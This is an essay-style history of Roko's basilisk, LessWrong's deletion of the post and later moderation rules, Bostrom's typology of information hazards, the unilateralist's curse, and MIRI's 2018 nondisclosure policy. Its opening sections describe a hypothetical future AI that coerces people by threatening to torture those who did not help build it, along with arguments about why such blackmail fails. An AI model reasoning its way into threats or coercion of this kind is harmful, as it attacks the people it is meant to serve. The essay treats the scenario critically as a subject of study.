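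Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way, and he urged SIAI to replace CEV with something that could not use threats against people who were trying to reduce risk. Many later accounts leave this out. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, for example, presents his question as whether to help the AI into existence or risk eternal punishment. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained the confusion in 2015. "If we build this AI, it will punish people who did not donate" is a conditional statement, and a person who accepts it can conclude that everyone should donate or, as Roko did, that nobody should build the AI.

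### Why the argument fails

Commenters on LessWrong objected that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did in the past, because punishment would use up resources and change nothing. This objection is conclusive for an AI that follows causal decision theory but, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2014, not for one that follows a theory like his. The reasoning that lets two such agents keep a bargain might also let one of them carry out a threat.

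A better reply is that people can make the threat pointless by ignoring it. Suppose the AI would lose *c* by punishing someone, and the threat raises the probability of a donation worth *b* by an amount *p*. The threat is worth making only if *pb* is greater than *c*. If a person ignores all such threats, *p* is zero, so the AI would lose *c* and gain nothing. Yudkowsky gave this answer, without the algebra, in his first response to Roko. He advised accepting mutually beneficial bargains with distant agents and ignoring all their attempts at blackmail.

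He later gave numbers for a similar policy in a different problem, in which two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. If the other person insists on $6 when $5 would be fair, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average (6 × 5/6 = 5) and gains nothing by being greedy. These policies are sensible, but they don't prove that agents who follow a theory like his are immune to blackmail. According to LessWrong, nobody had shown formally that such agents would give in to blackmail, or defined a situation in which it never benefits the blackmailer.

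The threat also requires knowledge that people do not have. Alice can read Bob's program, but no human can predict a superintelligence that well. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried to be. The AI would also have a strong reason to bluff, since it would do best if people feared the punishment and it never used resources to inflict it. Alice would need to know Bob extremely well to rule out a bluff.

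Roko's choice of AI is arbitrary too. A different AI might punish the people who had helped the first one, and nobody has grounds for thinking either AI much more likely than the other. In 2020, Roko compared his argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God in case there is a hell. The wager has the same problem, because there are many possible gods. Yudkowsky thought the scenario failed even without this objection, because an AI that tortured people for giving too little could not be acting on humanity's considered wishes.

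These objections refute the scenario in the post. They are less conclusive about two AIs that can read each other's programs, because the objection from ignorance does not apply there. Whether it was reasonable to worry about the post depends partly on whether one considers only Roko's scenario or every threat that resembles it.

### The deletion

Related ideas were already circulating before Roko's post. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed history, traces them to two LessWrong posts that Stuart Armstrong wrote earlier in 2010. In one, a confined AI tells its keeper that the keeper may be a simulation. The other discussed "acausal blackmail" (blackmail between parties with no causal contact), which Yudkowsky had described at an SIAI workshop. By July, according to RationalWiki, people at SIAI, where Roko was an intern, were discussing something like his argument.

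Roko posted the argument on 23 July. He mentioned that one person at SIAI had been so worried about this kind of punishment that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied on 24 July, according to Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). His reply, partly in capital letters, called Roko an idiot. He wrote that a superintelligence could have a motive to carry out such blackmail only if people thought about it in sufficient detail. He said he was banning the post so that it would not cause nightmares or supply that motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking it through knew the necessary detail, and was not sure that he knew it himself. But he complained that Roko had been clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" but not to keep quiet about it.

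Yudkowsky then deleted the post and all the comments, within four hours by RationalWiki's account. In a notice to users, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would be reason enough to shut the discussion down even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to drop the subject and said he would remove any further comments on it.

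These two statements are the best evidence of what Yudkowsky was thinking, and in them he explained himself without Bostrom's terms. They can't show whether another commenter in the deleted thread used "information hazard". The names that caught on did not come from Bostrom. One commenter compared the argument to the deadly picture in Langford's "BLIT". For some months people called it "the Forbidden Post", and early in 2011 a user first called it "Roko's basilisk".

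Roko deleted everything he had written on LessWrong and left. He came back briefly a few months later to say "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas". He still put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500.

### The protest

By the end of the year the ban had provoked a threat against Yudkowsky. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (2010), a user called waitingforgodel threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001% in response to every act of censorship on LessWrong. Waitingforgodel would do this by emailing, and perhaps phoning, people on the American right about a law that they would like but that would make a dangerous AI more likely to be built before a safe one. Yudkowsky had censored a post earlier that day, and waitingforgodel claimed to have carried out the threat twenty minutes later. A commenter calculated that a one-in-a-million increase in the chance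 of killing everyone alive amounted to about 6,790 deaths on average. Others pointed out that this left out everyone who might have lived in the future.

The protester denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a fine for driving without a seat belt, a rule announced in advance that changes the consequences of an act. The protester argued that Yudkowsky's ban was the same kind of rule. Yudkowsky ignored the threat, as he had told people to do with threats from Roko's AI.

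Users in the discussion were divided over the ban. One who had never seen the post was pleased that Yudkowsky had removed it, having learned from LessWrong that "information can hurt you in certain circumstances". This is very close to Bostrom's idea, though the commenter did not use his term. Another user had read the post, thought it silly and forgotten the details.

A third user distinguished the threat from a future AI, which seemed extremely unlikely, from the distress the idea was causing some readers, which was real and might by itself justify the ban. The user called this distress a "pseudo-basilisk". Yudkowsky had separated the same two dangers in July, when he listed nightmares and the motive for blackmail as different reasons and wrote that the psychological damage was reason enough even if the argument was false. In Bostrom's terms, the distress is a psychological reaction hazard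 and the threat is, roughly, a commitment hazard. People on LessWrong were therefore making one of the typology's most useful distinctions without using its terms.

### Did Yudkowsky believe it?

Critics took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky thought Roko was right. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added an account of the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, assuring readers that LessWrong's leading figures really did believe the idea was too dangerous to know. In July 2014 David Auerbach made the more careful claim in *Slate* that Yudkowsky did not believe the AI would exist but thought the idea of it was dangerous.

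Yudkowsky answered on Reddit that August. He said he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko because he was shocked that anyone would think they had found an idea that would get people tortured and then promptly post it on the internet. It had never occurred to him that Roko's scenario might be correct, but he had automatically generalised from it to a large class of similar scenarios and was afraid that some unknown variant might work. He thought none of them could do a reader any good, so he considered it common sense, and the obvious procedure, not to spread "potential information hazards".

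Yudkowsky's statements from 2010 support much of this. He wrote that Roko's claims were hopefully false and that there was an obvious way to make the threat ineffective, which someone convinced by Roko would hardly have written. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do "extremely evil things". He therefore took the danger seriously without accepting the scenario, and Auerbach's version is closer to the truth than RationalWiki's.

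Yudkowsky's 2010 statements did not mention two parts of the later account: a family of variants that somebody might repair, and a procedure for information hazards. His demand that people keep their mouths shut does come to much the same thing as the procedure. He may have had both in mind and been too angry to explain them. Or four years of argument, and a term that became common only after the decision, may have made a hasty decision look more orderly than it was.

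Even in 2014, Yudkowsky explained the idea by referring to the short story "BLIT" rather than to Bostrom. He compared deleting the post to cleaning the story's deadly picture off the walls. He also used "infohazard" in its narrower sense, to mean something that damages the minds that contain it.

His claim that the post could benefit nobody is debatable. Roko thought he had found a flaw in SIAI's plan for a safe AI, and if he was right, the designers needed to know. When a LessWrong user raised this point in 2015, Bensinger replied that Roko could have attacked utilitarian reasoning with a standard example, such as the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. By Roko's own reasoning, that would not have put readers at risk. If Roko was an intern at SIAI, he could also have raised the flaw privately. So even if the information was useful, he did not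 need to post it publicly.

### Were readers harmed?

Some people were certainly distressed. Besides the nightmares that Roko reported and the damage that Yudkowsky mentioned, several users in the late 2010 discussion wrote that they wished they had not read the post. RationalWiki's editors later received emails from frightened LessWrong readers who wanted help and could not discuss the idea on LessWrong. The press also repeated a rumour that a reader had a nervous breakdown, but none of the accounts above supports it.

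It is hard to say how much of the distress came from the post itself. One user in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* had not taken the post seriously when it appeared. Their "severe mental trauma" began later, after they learned of the censorship and concluded that other people thought the danger was real. They attributed much of the trauma to existing anxiety and depression, which had ordinary causes such as isolation.

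A 2016 survey asked past and present LessWrong users whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of about 1,600 who answered, 8.8% said yes, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4% said no. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the community. The question also didn't distinguish momentary unease from lasting fear, and by 2016 many people would have learned of the argument through the publicity the ban attracted.

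### How the ban backfired

RationalWiki's editors thought that LessWrong's users would normally have voted down a post like Roko's and forgotten it. The post was so full of the forum's jargon that an outsider could hardly have followed it, but the deletion gave people a reason to look for it. A newcomer reading through old threads saw mentions of a "basilisk", became "extremely curious", and asked what it was. Other users talked the newcomer out of looking.

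Moderators kept removing discussions of the topic, including many comments that explained why the argument was wrong. As a result, the people who were most frightened had the least access to reassurance. LessWrong's users also could not tell outsiders what they thought, so RationalWiki was the main source on the affair for several years. After the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned Roko's basilisk in November 2014, a user in the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* suggested that the forum might publish a page on what its members thought, and noted that RationalWiki's page was at the top of Google's results.

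LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, more than five years after imposing it, and published such a page. Bensinger wrote an accompanying account in which he blamed much of the mythology on the forum's own moderation. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky thought someone might repair the argument, he should not have made an example of Roko on a public thread. If Yudkowsky did not think so, or stopped thinking so, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real information hazards. Yudkowsky had used the same term to justify the deletion. He later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

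### Applying the typology

Bostrom defined an information hazard as involving true information. Roko's post could fit that definition even though its conclusion was false, because readers could be hurt by learning two true things: that Roko had made the argument, and that it drew on assumptions some of them held. If a reader was frightened only because Roko had convinced them of something false, the case would not meet the definition.

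This fits Bostrom's category of *ideological hazard*, in which information does harm by combining with false beliefs or incomplete knowledge. A reader who already believed that copies of a person are that person, and that a good AI would make whatever threats produced the most good, was in much the same position as the man in Bostrom's example whose scripture told him to drink sea water. The post showed such readers where their beliefs seemed to lead. Auerbach similarly wrote that the argument endangered only those who accepted its premises.

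Some readers were anxious even though they thought the argument was silly. This is a psychological reaction hazard. It may also be what Bostrom called a *neuropsychological hazard*, a bad effect of information that arises from how human brains are built and would not occur in a more ideal mind. A mind whose fears matched its beliefs would not be anxious about a threat it considered silly.

Other entries in Bostrom's typology apply only if some version of the argument works. Reading the post would then create a commitment hazard, as in Bostrom's blackmail example, and a knowing-too-much hazard, because Roko's AI punishes people for what they knew and spares the ignorant. Yudkowsky's fear that somebody might repair the argument concerns an idea hazard.

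The ban itself created two of the hazards in the typology. It created an attention hazard by drawing attention to the post. It also created a signaling hazard, because people who could not read the post could still see how strongly Yudkowsky had reacted to it, and they drew conclusions about his beliefs. Bostrom had warned that serious researchers may avoid subjects that attract cranks to protect their reputations, leaving important work undone. Some LessWrong users opposed the ban for a related reason: they feared it made AI safety research look like a joke.

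Yudkowsky acted against the draft's warning about clumsy suppression. He announced in capital letters that the idea was dangerous, maintained the ban for years, and removed the rebuttals along with the argument. But nothing he wrote in 2010 shows that he had read the warning, so he may not have knowingly ignored it. The warning also does not rule out every kind of removal. A quiet request from a moderator that Roko take the post down in its first hour would not obviously have been clumsy.

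The absence of Bostrom's terms from an angry comment is weak evidence that the typology did not guide Yudkowsky, since few people cite philosophy papers when they are angry. His handling of the post is somewhat stronger evidence, because it went against the draft's practical advice. The documented connection came later, when the typology helped LessWrong's users explain what had gone wrong. A page that LessWrong published in 2015 has a section on information hazards, which quotes Bostrom's remark that the best response is often no response and concludes that people should be careful about visibly suppressing dangerous ideas.

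### The episode since 2025

News coverage of the community still mentions Roko's basilisk. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a fringe group known as the Zizians, was preoccupied with it. The newspaper quoted a passage from LaSota's blog about being tortured until the end of the universe by a coalition of unfriendly AIs. That threat differs from the one Roko described, which came from an AI that was supposed to be friendly.

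Critics also use the episode against Yudkowsky's more recent work. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post online by July 2026, brings it up to discredit *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares about the dangers of AI. The blogger calls Roko's argument an "unhinged" belief that came from Yudkowsky's website, and explains the ban by quoting LessWrong's statement that it was part of "a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards". Yudkowsky mentioned no such policy in either of his July 2010 statements.

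## How did the term enter LessWrong's rules and everyday norms?

LessWrong had no written rule about information hazards until December 2012, nearly two and a half years after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post. The "general site policy" that LessWrong later used to explain the ban was therefore unwritten in 2010, if it existed at all. Yudkowsky introduced the 2012 rules as an attempt to codify "the informal rules I've been working by", so he may have had some policy in mind all along. But users pointed out at the time that the written rule did not fit the ban very well.

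### A wiki page, then a rule

The term reached the forum's wiki first, in an entry that the contributor Alex_Altair created on 14 June 2012, according to its revision history. The entry quoted Bostrom's definition and copied his table of hazards. It also linked to a page on "computation hazards", the harm a program might do merely by running. It mentioned that anyone making policies about information should consider the possibility of such hazards, but gave no instructions about what people should post.

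Yudkowsky made two new rules that December. On 23 December he announced that moderators might delete posts about violence against identifiable people, even hypothetical violence. A user had just written such a post. Yudkowsky argued that these discussions made LessWrong look bad and that anyone who talks about a proposed crime on the internet is a hopeless criminal. Early on 26 December he posted a general deletion policy. Both dates come from riceissa's list, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*. He was dealing that week with a threat to the forum's reputation, not with a newly revealed dangerous discovery.

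The policy left most moderation to users' votes. Moderators could also delete spam, harassment, personal information, comments by prolific trolls and replies that encouraged them. They could delete material covered by the policy's "Information Hazards" heading, as well as discussion of topics that moderators had asked people to stop discussing. The policy did not require moderators to delete anything.

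To explain information hazards, Yudkowsky used the 1997 episode of *Pokémon* whose flashing colours set off seizures in Japan. He wrote that 685 children went to hospital and that most of them had seen the flashes in news reports rather than in the episode itself. If that were true, the journalists who showed the flashes to warn the public would have done more damage than the cartoon, and this would have been a very good argument for a rule against reposting.

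Users checked the story and doubted it. One quoted an account in which the flashes appeared at about 6:51 pm and 618 children had reached hospital by 7:30. News programmes replayed the sequence later that evening and more children fell ill, but nobody knows how many. If the two totals count the same thing, at most 67 of the 685, or about 10%, went to hospital after 7:30. The same account attributed many of the cases to mass hysteria. Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember to correct the text.

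Yudkowsky may have taken the example from Bostrom's paper, which gives the same figure of 685 in a footnote. The match is weak evidence, because 685 was the widely reported total. The heading is better evidence. By December 2012 the forum's own wiki defined "information hazard" and attached Bostrom's name to it. Yudkowsky had plainly picked up the term by then, though he could have learned it without reading Bostrom's advice on when to suppress information.

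### What users thought of it

One user noticed that the entry on information hazards excluded "mental health reasons" and so seemed not to cover the basilisk, which moderators were still removing. Another answered that a true basilisk would be more than a mental health risk, but doubted that anyone had found one. A third recalled hearing that a few people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had nightmares after reading Roko's post. The second user replied that setting off an existing problem is different from causing one.

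The exclusion is surprising because in July 2010 Yudkowsky had treated psychological damage to readers as reason enough to end the discussion. If the 2012 policy codified the rules he had been working by, it left that one out.

A second objection was that the clause about topics people had been asked to drop made the others more or less redundant. The user who raised it did not entirely mind, reasoning that a moderator who deletes something because he says so is at least being clear, and that readers can tolerate his quirks without agreeing that a post was dangerous. Someone replied that Yudkowsky was trying to explain more than that.

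Moderators had long since told people to stop discussing the basilisk, so the clause about forbidden topics already let them delete those discussions. Yudkowsky's "Information Hazards" heading gave a reason for doing so. It also let moderators delete the first post on a subject, as Yudkowsky had done with Roko's, whereas the clause about forbidden topics applied only after a warning.

Several people objected to deletion more generally. The owner of another discussion list wrote that for at least a decade he had blocked only spam and the occasional wildly off-topic post, without trouble. He put the disagreement down to differences in values or personality and saw little point in arguing. Others agreed with the policy or found it ordinary. Users also made practical suggestions, such as returning deleted posts to their authors so that the work was not lost. After one user asked that the policy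 be easy to find, another linked it from a page in the wiki's sidebar. Yudkowsky had expected to have to delete his announcement before long, but it stayed up.

Several users had raised arguments about suppression in the discussion of violence three days earlier. One warned that people might find arguments for violence more convincing if they knew moderators were hiding them. Another thought the rule itself would suggest that LessWrong had a particular problem with members who advocated violence. A third argued that once a forum deletes some posts, it seems to approve of those it leaves up. Bostrom would call the first two an attention hazard and a signaling hazard. The users made these points without his terms, much as others had in the argument over Roko's post.

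A student who had planned to give the Singularity Institute about $100 was now unsure, and said this was more because of Yudkowsky's replies in that discussion than because of the rule.

### Warnings and a separate room

In early 2013 a moderator deleted a comment that linked to a piece about Roko's basilisk by the science fiction writer Charles Stross, and told the commenter not to link to possible information hazards "without clear warning signs". The moderator compared the piece to a notoriously disgusting image that people tricked one another into opening. Another user then reposted the link below a warning that LessWrong's administrator considered the contents an information hazard, and this version stayed up.

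This rule was much milder than the one from 2010. It let readers decide for themselves whether to view a page, at least if it was on somebody else's website. The term "information hazard" may have helped make the change possible by giving moderators a short, fairly neutral label to put on a link. But the moderator justified the warning by comparing it to the courtesy most forums already observed for obscene or upsetting pictures, so the same rule could probably have used the words "disturbing content" instead.

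Yudkowsky also gave people a place to argue outside the forum, announcing an official uncensored LessWrong thread on Reddit on 5 February 2013, according to riceissa's list. A user later suggested sending other quarrels about the forum to Reddit too, because this seemed to have worked for the basilisk.

Most disputes about deletion did not involve dangerous information. Yudkowsky later deleted a comment that accused a group of organisers of being like a cult, though nobody considered it hazardous. He thought about adding a clause to the deletion policy to protect people who report on community projects. He explained that years earlier one persistent critic had made writing so unpleasant that he would probably have stopped if he had not begun deleting the critic's comments. Opponents answered that a community devoted to rationality ought to be good at hearing criticism. One of them said the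 deletion had made them "insatiable curious" about the comment, and that they thought about it far more than they would have otherwise.

Around 2014 a regular user estimated that anything that could be called censorship happened on LessWrong less than once a year. The user thought this rarity might be why people talked about it so much, since daily deletions would be boring. From memory, the user listed three things that moderators discouraged: inventing scenarios in which an AI makes extortionate threats, discussing harm to particular people or organisations, and replying to downvoted comments, which lost the person replying some points. Only the first concerns information hazards. If the estimate was right, the heading in the deletion policy applied to only a handful of decisions, nearly all about one topic.

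### Silence as a virtue

People on LessWrong came to admire holding back from posting more than the rule about deleting what had already been posted. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known writers from the forum, argued for holding back in "The Virtue of Silence", which LessWrong's *Virtue of Silence* dates to 14 June 2013.

Alexander started from a *New York Times* ethics column in which a doctor asked whether to report that a patient had confessed in confidence to helping send an innocent man to prison. The usual argument against reporting is that patients will stop confiding in doctors if they expect doctors to report them. Alexander pointed out that hardly anyone would hear about one doctor's decision, but many people would read a national newspaper's recommendation to break a confidence, so the column could do more harm to trust in doctors than the doctor could. In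 Bostrom's terms this is a norm hazard, because medical confidentiality depends on what people expect of one another.

Alexander argued that silence is an unusually hard virtue because nobody sees it. Someone who practises other virtues gets praise, or at worst attacks from people whose disapproval is gratifying. Someone who decides against publishing gets neither, and "no one even knows you made a courageous moral choice". To make this argument, he had to repeat the story to his own readers, a problem for anyone who recommends silence using a real example.

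LessWrong now has a tag named after the essay. Below a passage from Alexander, the tag's page has a note saying that a long list of posts would follow, except that their authors wisely did not write them. The page was last edited on 1 April 2023, so the joke may have been for April Fools' Day. It also reflects a real difficulty in measuring the norm, because people who keep quiet about dangerous ideas leave the same record as people who have none.

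### The unilateralist's curse

"The Unilateralist's Curse", a 2016 paper by Bostrom, the philosopher Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, comes closer than the typology or Alexander's essay to explaining how to decide whether to keep quiet. It considers situations in which several well-meaning people could each take some action alone but disagree about whether it would do good. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

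The most optimistic member of the group decides for everybody. Suppose that releasing some information would do more harm than good. Each person estimates the value of releasing it, with some error, and releases it if the estimate is positive. The information gets out if even one person overestimates the value by enough, however sensible the others are. Bidders in an auction have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. If an oil field is worth the same to every company, the highest bidder probably overestimated the oil.

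If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly releasing the information, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, the chance is 41% for five people and about 65% for ten, so a group of ten careful people is more likely than not to make a mistake that each would probably avoid alone. To reduce the risk for ten people to 10%, each person's chance of error would have to be only about 1%.

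Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested several remedies. Members of the group can share their evidence. If they can't communicate, each can treat being the only one who wants to act as a sign of having made a mistake, and demand stronger evidence before going ahead. They can also let a vote or an agreed authority decide. If the ten people in the example vote and release the information only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 65% to about 1 in 6,800. In general, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity.

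Common everyday advice on LessWrong and in effective altruism is to show a worrying draft privately to a few trusted people before posting it. Even one second opinion can help a lot. Suppose each of the ten must first persuade an outside colleague, who also has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Each person's chance of wrongly releasing the information is then 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the chance that at least one of them does so is just under 10%.

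These figures depend on people's errors being independent, and friends' errors rarely are, because people tend to trust those who have read the same things and share their fears. If two colleagues would always make the same mistakes, neither gains anything by asking the other. But the original danger is also smaller in a group whose members all think alike. Ten people who always reach the same conclusion are no more likely to err than one. Consultation also risks a leak, because everyone who reads the draft learns the secret. If each reader has a 2% chance of letting it slip, showing it to ten of them creates an 18% chance of a leak.

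The same arithmetic can count against secrecy. Suppose that publishing something would be good, but any of ten people can veto it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that useful information stays hidden is then 65%. The direction of the curse depends on whether one person can release the information or one person can block it. A research group in which any colleague's worry is enough to stop a paper is prone to withholding too much, even though its members may think they are guarding against harmful releases.

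Bostrom and his co-authors admitted that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them if they could. The principle makes most sense where a mistake is hard to undo, as with publication, and where the people involved do not already conform too much.

The curse helps explain why deletion so often fails on a forum. Even if every moderator and nearly every user agrees to keep an idea quiet, one person with a copy can post it elsewhere, as happened with the basilisk. In the discussion of censorship from around 2014, a user made the related argument about AI research that several people usually make a discovery at about the same time once the groundwork exists, so keeping it off LessWrong would only ensure that "someone less scrupulous publishes first". That is too strong as a general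 rule, since even a short delay can be valuable and most people who find something do not publish it at once. Another user thought secrets last when the people who know them benefit from keeping them, and observed that anyone can find Scientology's hidden teachings online but not the recipe for Coca-Cola.

The EA Forum lists the unilateralist's curse as a topic related to information hazards, and people often cite the two together. But the argument about the curse applies to any action that one member of a group can take for all of them, and it doesn't depend on a classification of harms. A person could follow the advice to consult colleagues without having heard of an idea hazard.

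### How the meaning moved

From the start of the term's practical use on LessWrong, people used it in a narrow sense, for ideas that harm whoever learns them. The wiki page of June 2012 had Bostrom's broad definition, but the first written rule, six months later, already had an example in which the victims were the viewers. In the warnings of 2013, the hazard was also to the person who clicks. People probably used the narrow sense because the basilisk was the case that everyone knew.

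Fiction may have shifted the word's meaning in the same direction. The SCP Foundation, a collaborative website of horror stories written as the files of a secret agency, uses "infohazard" for information that harms or changes the people who know it, and "cognitohazard" for things that are dangerous to perceive, such as Langford's deadly pictures. Many LessWrong readers knew these stories, in which the agency locks away monsters, haunted objects and lethal sentences, so they are a plausible source of the mystical connotations that Yudkowsky complained about in 2022.

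The broad sense came back in writing about dangers to other people. In *Bioinfohazards* (2019), Megan Crawford, Finan Adamson and Jeffrey Ladish wrote about information that could help someone cause a biological disaster. They considered careless people as well as malicious ones, distinguished general concepts from details of how to carry them out, and listed the drawbacks of secrecy. Michael Aird's article for Convergence Analysis followed in 2020. One reader went beyond correcting the definition and pointed out that accurate plans for a nuclear reactor could cause a disaster if the builders made mistakes in following them. The reader proposed "stability" as a name for how well a design tolerates such mistakes.

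Aird also corrected the EA Forum's reference page, where he edited under the name MichaelA. The page had defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading "potentially dangerous information". He objected that this definition did not require the information to be true, and that it suggested the information itself must be dangerous. The second point is misleading for attention hazards, where the harm comes from drawing attention to something people could already have found. He replaced the definition with Bostrom's. Another editor later shortened it to a risk arising from the spread of true information, which keeps both corrections. An early version of the page dated the concept to 2009, and an editor changed this to 2011.

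In April 2020 an editor cut most of the text about Bostrom from LessWrong's old wiki entry, including the table, and defined an information hazard as "some information which could harm people if known". This definition left out the word "true", so it also covered false information that could harm people. Both the table and the word were restored in October. In 2021 another editor expanded the possible victims from people to other sentient beings. The page did not list "infohazard" as a short form until February 2024, long after it had become the usual word.

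LessWrong's current definition still differs slightly from Bostrom's, because it equates the hazard with the information rather than with the risk of spreading it. This makes a fact a hazard in every setting, whereas on Bostrom's definition the same fact can be harmless in one setting and create a hazard in another. Treating the fact itself as the hazard makes it easier to treat as forbidden. The page also quotes Bostrom's wording a few lines further down.

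Two new words might have ended the confusion. Yudkowsky's "exfohazard" was for secrets that endanger society, which would have left "infohazard" for ideas that harm the knower. People who wanted to keep Bostrom's usage could borrow "cognitohazard" for ideas that harm the knower. Either proposal would be equally clear if everyone adopted it, but they give "infohazard" different meanings, so a reader who sees the word alone still has to guess which is meant. LessWrong's entry uses neither word. Its examples of an information hazard are a formula for making cold fusion in a garage, which would be dangerous to everyone, and an idea that causes great mental harm to people, so it accepts both senses without distinguishing them.

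### The unused subtypes

The general term "information hazard" spread much further than any of the subtypes in Bostrom's table. LessWrong's entry reproduces the whole table but defines only the artificial intelligence hazard, which has little to do with how people on the forum use the general term. Few readers probably consult the table, because nobody has corrected the misspelling "Competiveness hazard", which has been there since at least October 2020.

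The subtypes are also rare where they would have been most useful. None of the objections to Yudkowsky's rules described above used a subtype, though several users worked out the idea behind one for themselves. No title in riceissa's list, which runs from May 2009 to December 2018, contains the word "hazard", though Yudkowsky could have used the terms within a post. The subtypes appear on LessWrong and the EA Forum mostly when somebody is explaining Bostrom's paper. The main exception seems to be "attention hazard", which people who work on biological risks use when they worry about directing terrorists towards a particular pathogen.

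This evidence doesn't give an exact ratio, but the general term is clearly far more common than all of its subtypes combined. That weakens the case that the typology shaped decisions. The word "infohazard" alone conveys only that there is some reason for care, not who would be hurt, how, or what might help.

### Can the word protect a claim from criticism?

Calling something an infohazard gives others a reason not to ask about it. Critics complain that this protects bad arguments, since nobody can test a claim of danger without seeing the supposedly dangerous material. In the discussion of the deletion policy, for example, one user believed that Roko's argument would not harm a rational reader and that censorship was preventing "an interesting debate about why". If the user was right, the policy was suppressing evidence that it was unnecessary. The user declined to say more because of the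 censorship, and offered to edit the comment if it already said too much.

Outsiders had a similar difficulty. In the exchange from around 2014, someone who had searched the web for material that LessWrong had censored found nothing that seemed particularly dangerous. The searcher saw that this proved little, since the censorship might have been very effective, or the searcher might have lacked the imagination to recognise the danger. There may also have been nothing dangerous to find. Another user in the same exchange stated confidently that LessWrong censored information to protect the future of mankind, not readers' feelings. When asked whether the moderators had said so, the user admitted to having inferred it from reading the forum.

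Defenders can rightly reply that some information is dangerous and that a rule requiring people to prove it in public would defeat itself. A biologist who has found an easy way to make a virus more lethal can't be expected to post the method to win an argument. But this justifies withholding the method from the public, not from everyone. The biologist can show it to a few critics who have no stake in the answer and who can report whether the worry is reasonable. The biologist can also usually name the kind of harm and who would suffer it without giving the method away. A claim of danger deserves less trust when its author refuses to do even that.

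A different reply is that the complaint exaggerates what LessWrong was hiding. One user remarked that if Yudkowsky or MIRI had dark secrets, they surely never made it to the forum. This is probably right about LessWrong, since the one subject its moderators consistently suppressed remained available on other websites. But the reply does not help in judging an organisation that does keep its research private, because outsiders have no comparable source to check.

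Bostrom's subtypes of information hazard could have made such claims easier to test. "This is an infohazard" is hard to argue with, but a reviewer can check the claim that "this is a data hazard, because the paper contains a working recipe." Calling something an attention hazard invites the question of how much attention the idea already has. The complaint about the word "infohazard" is largely that people adopted the general term but not the subtypes.

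### The forum's rules since 2018

A new team relaunched LessWrong in 2018. One of its members wrote that deleting a post for any reason other than spam or obvious crime would be extremely rare and "a very big deal". But the team declined to promise never to do so, because it could imagine cases in which it would regret the promise, and it preferred to say this openly in advance. The statement leaves room for deleting an information hazard and, unlike the 2012 policy, does not list grounds for deletion.

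Since April 2020, the forum's entry on information hazards has also included an instruction to contributors to use the tag for discussing the phenomenon and what to do about it, not for posting actual hazards. This is sensible, if only because a page that collected real hazards would help anyone who wanted to misuse them.

The moderators' public disputes are about subjects other than information hazards. LessWrong's *LW Moderation* lists thirty-three posts on moderation, from April 2009 to May 2026. They deal with users who voted down everything an enemy wrote, limits on how often people may comment, text generated by language models, and whether one abrasive critic was good for the forum. None has "information hazard" or "infohazard" in its title, and neither of Yudkowsky's rules from December 2012 is on the list. Moderators banned the critic, Said Achmiz, in August 2025, and users were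 still arguing about it the following May. Several of the changes on the list made moderation more visible. The team introduced a public log of moderators' actions in 2018 and, in 2023, a section where anyone can read the posts and comments it has rejected.

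## What did MIRI's 2018 nondisclosure policy say, and what reasons did it give?

In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research results to itself. Its summary gave five reasons. Three were unrelated to dangerous information: MIRI was in a hurry, outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas, and explaining those ideas took time away from research. The other two came from a fear that AI safety research might also help people make AI more powerful. The announcement doesn't use the term "information hazard".

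### The rule and what it covered

Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, announced the policy on 22 November in a post he wrote with other staff. Most results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". That decision would usually be based on "a specific anticipated safety upside", so a result would not normally qualify just because it seemed harmless.

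Soares did not say who would make these decisions. The closest he came was a footnote about closed research retreats, where everyone understood that ideas would not leave the room except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. If MIRI had applied that standard to all its work, any participant could have blocked a release, and a group that gives every member a veto tends to withhold too much.

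MIRI was more flexible than that in at least one case. When Evan Hubinger joined in late 2019, he wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his research would remain public by default, because he and MIRI had agreed that it was "a reasonable exception". A commenter on the post thought that if everyone on a project considered it obviously fit for publication, they should publish it without much bureaucracy, and that the policy existed "to enable researchers", not to burden them with procedures. The commenter also expected many people to judge their own work safe too quickly, because careers in machine learning reward publication. These remarks came a year after the announcement, so they are better evidence of how people applied the policy than of what MIRI first intended.

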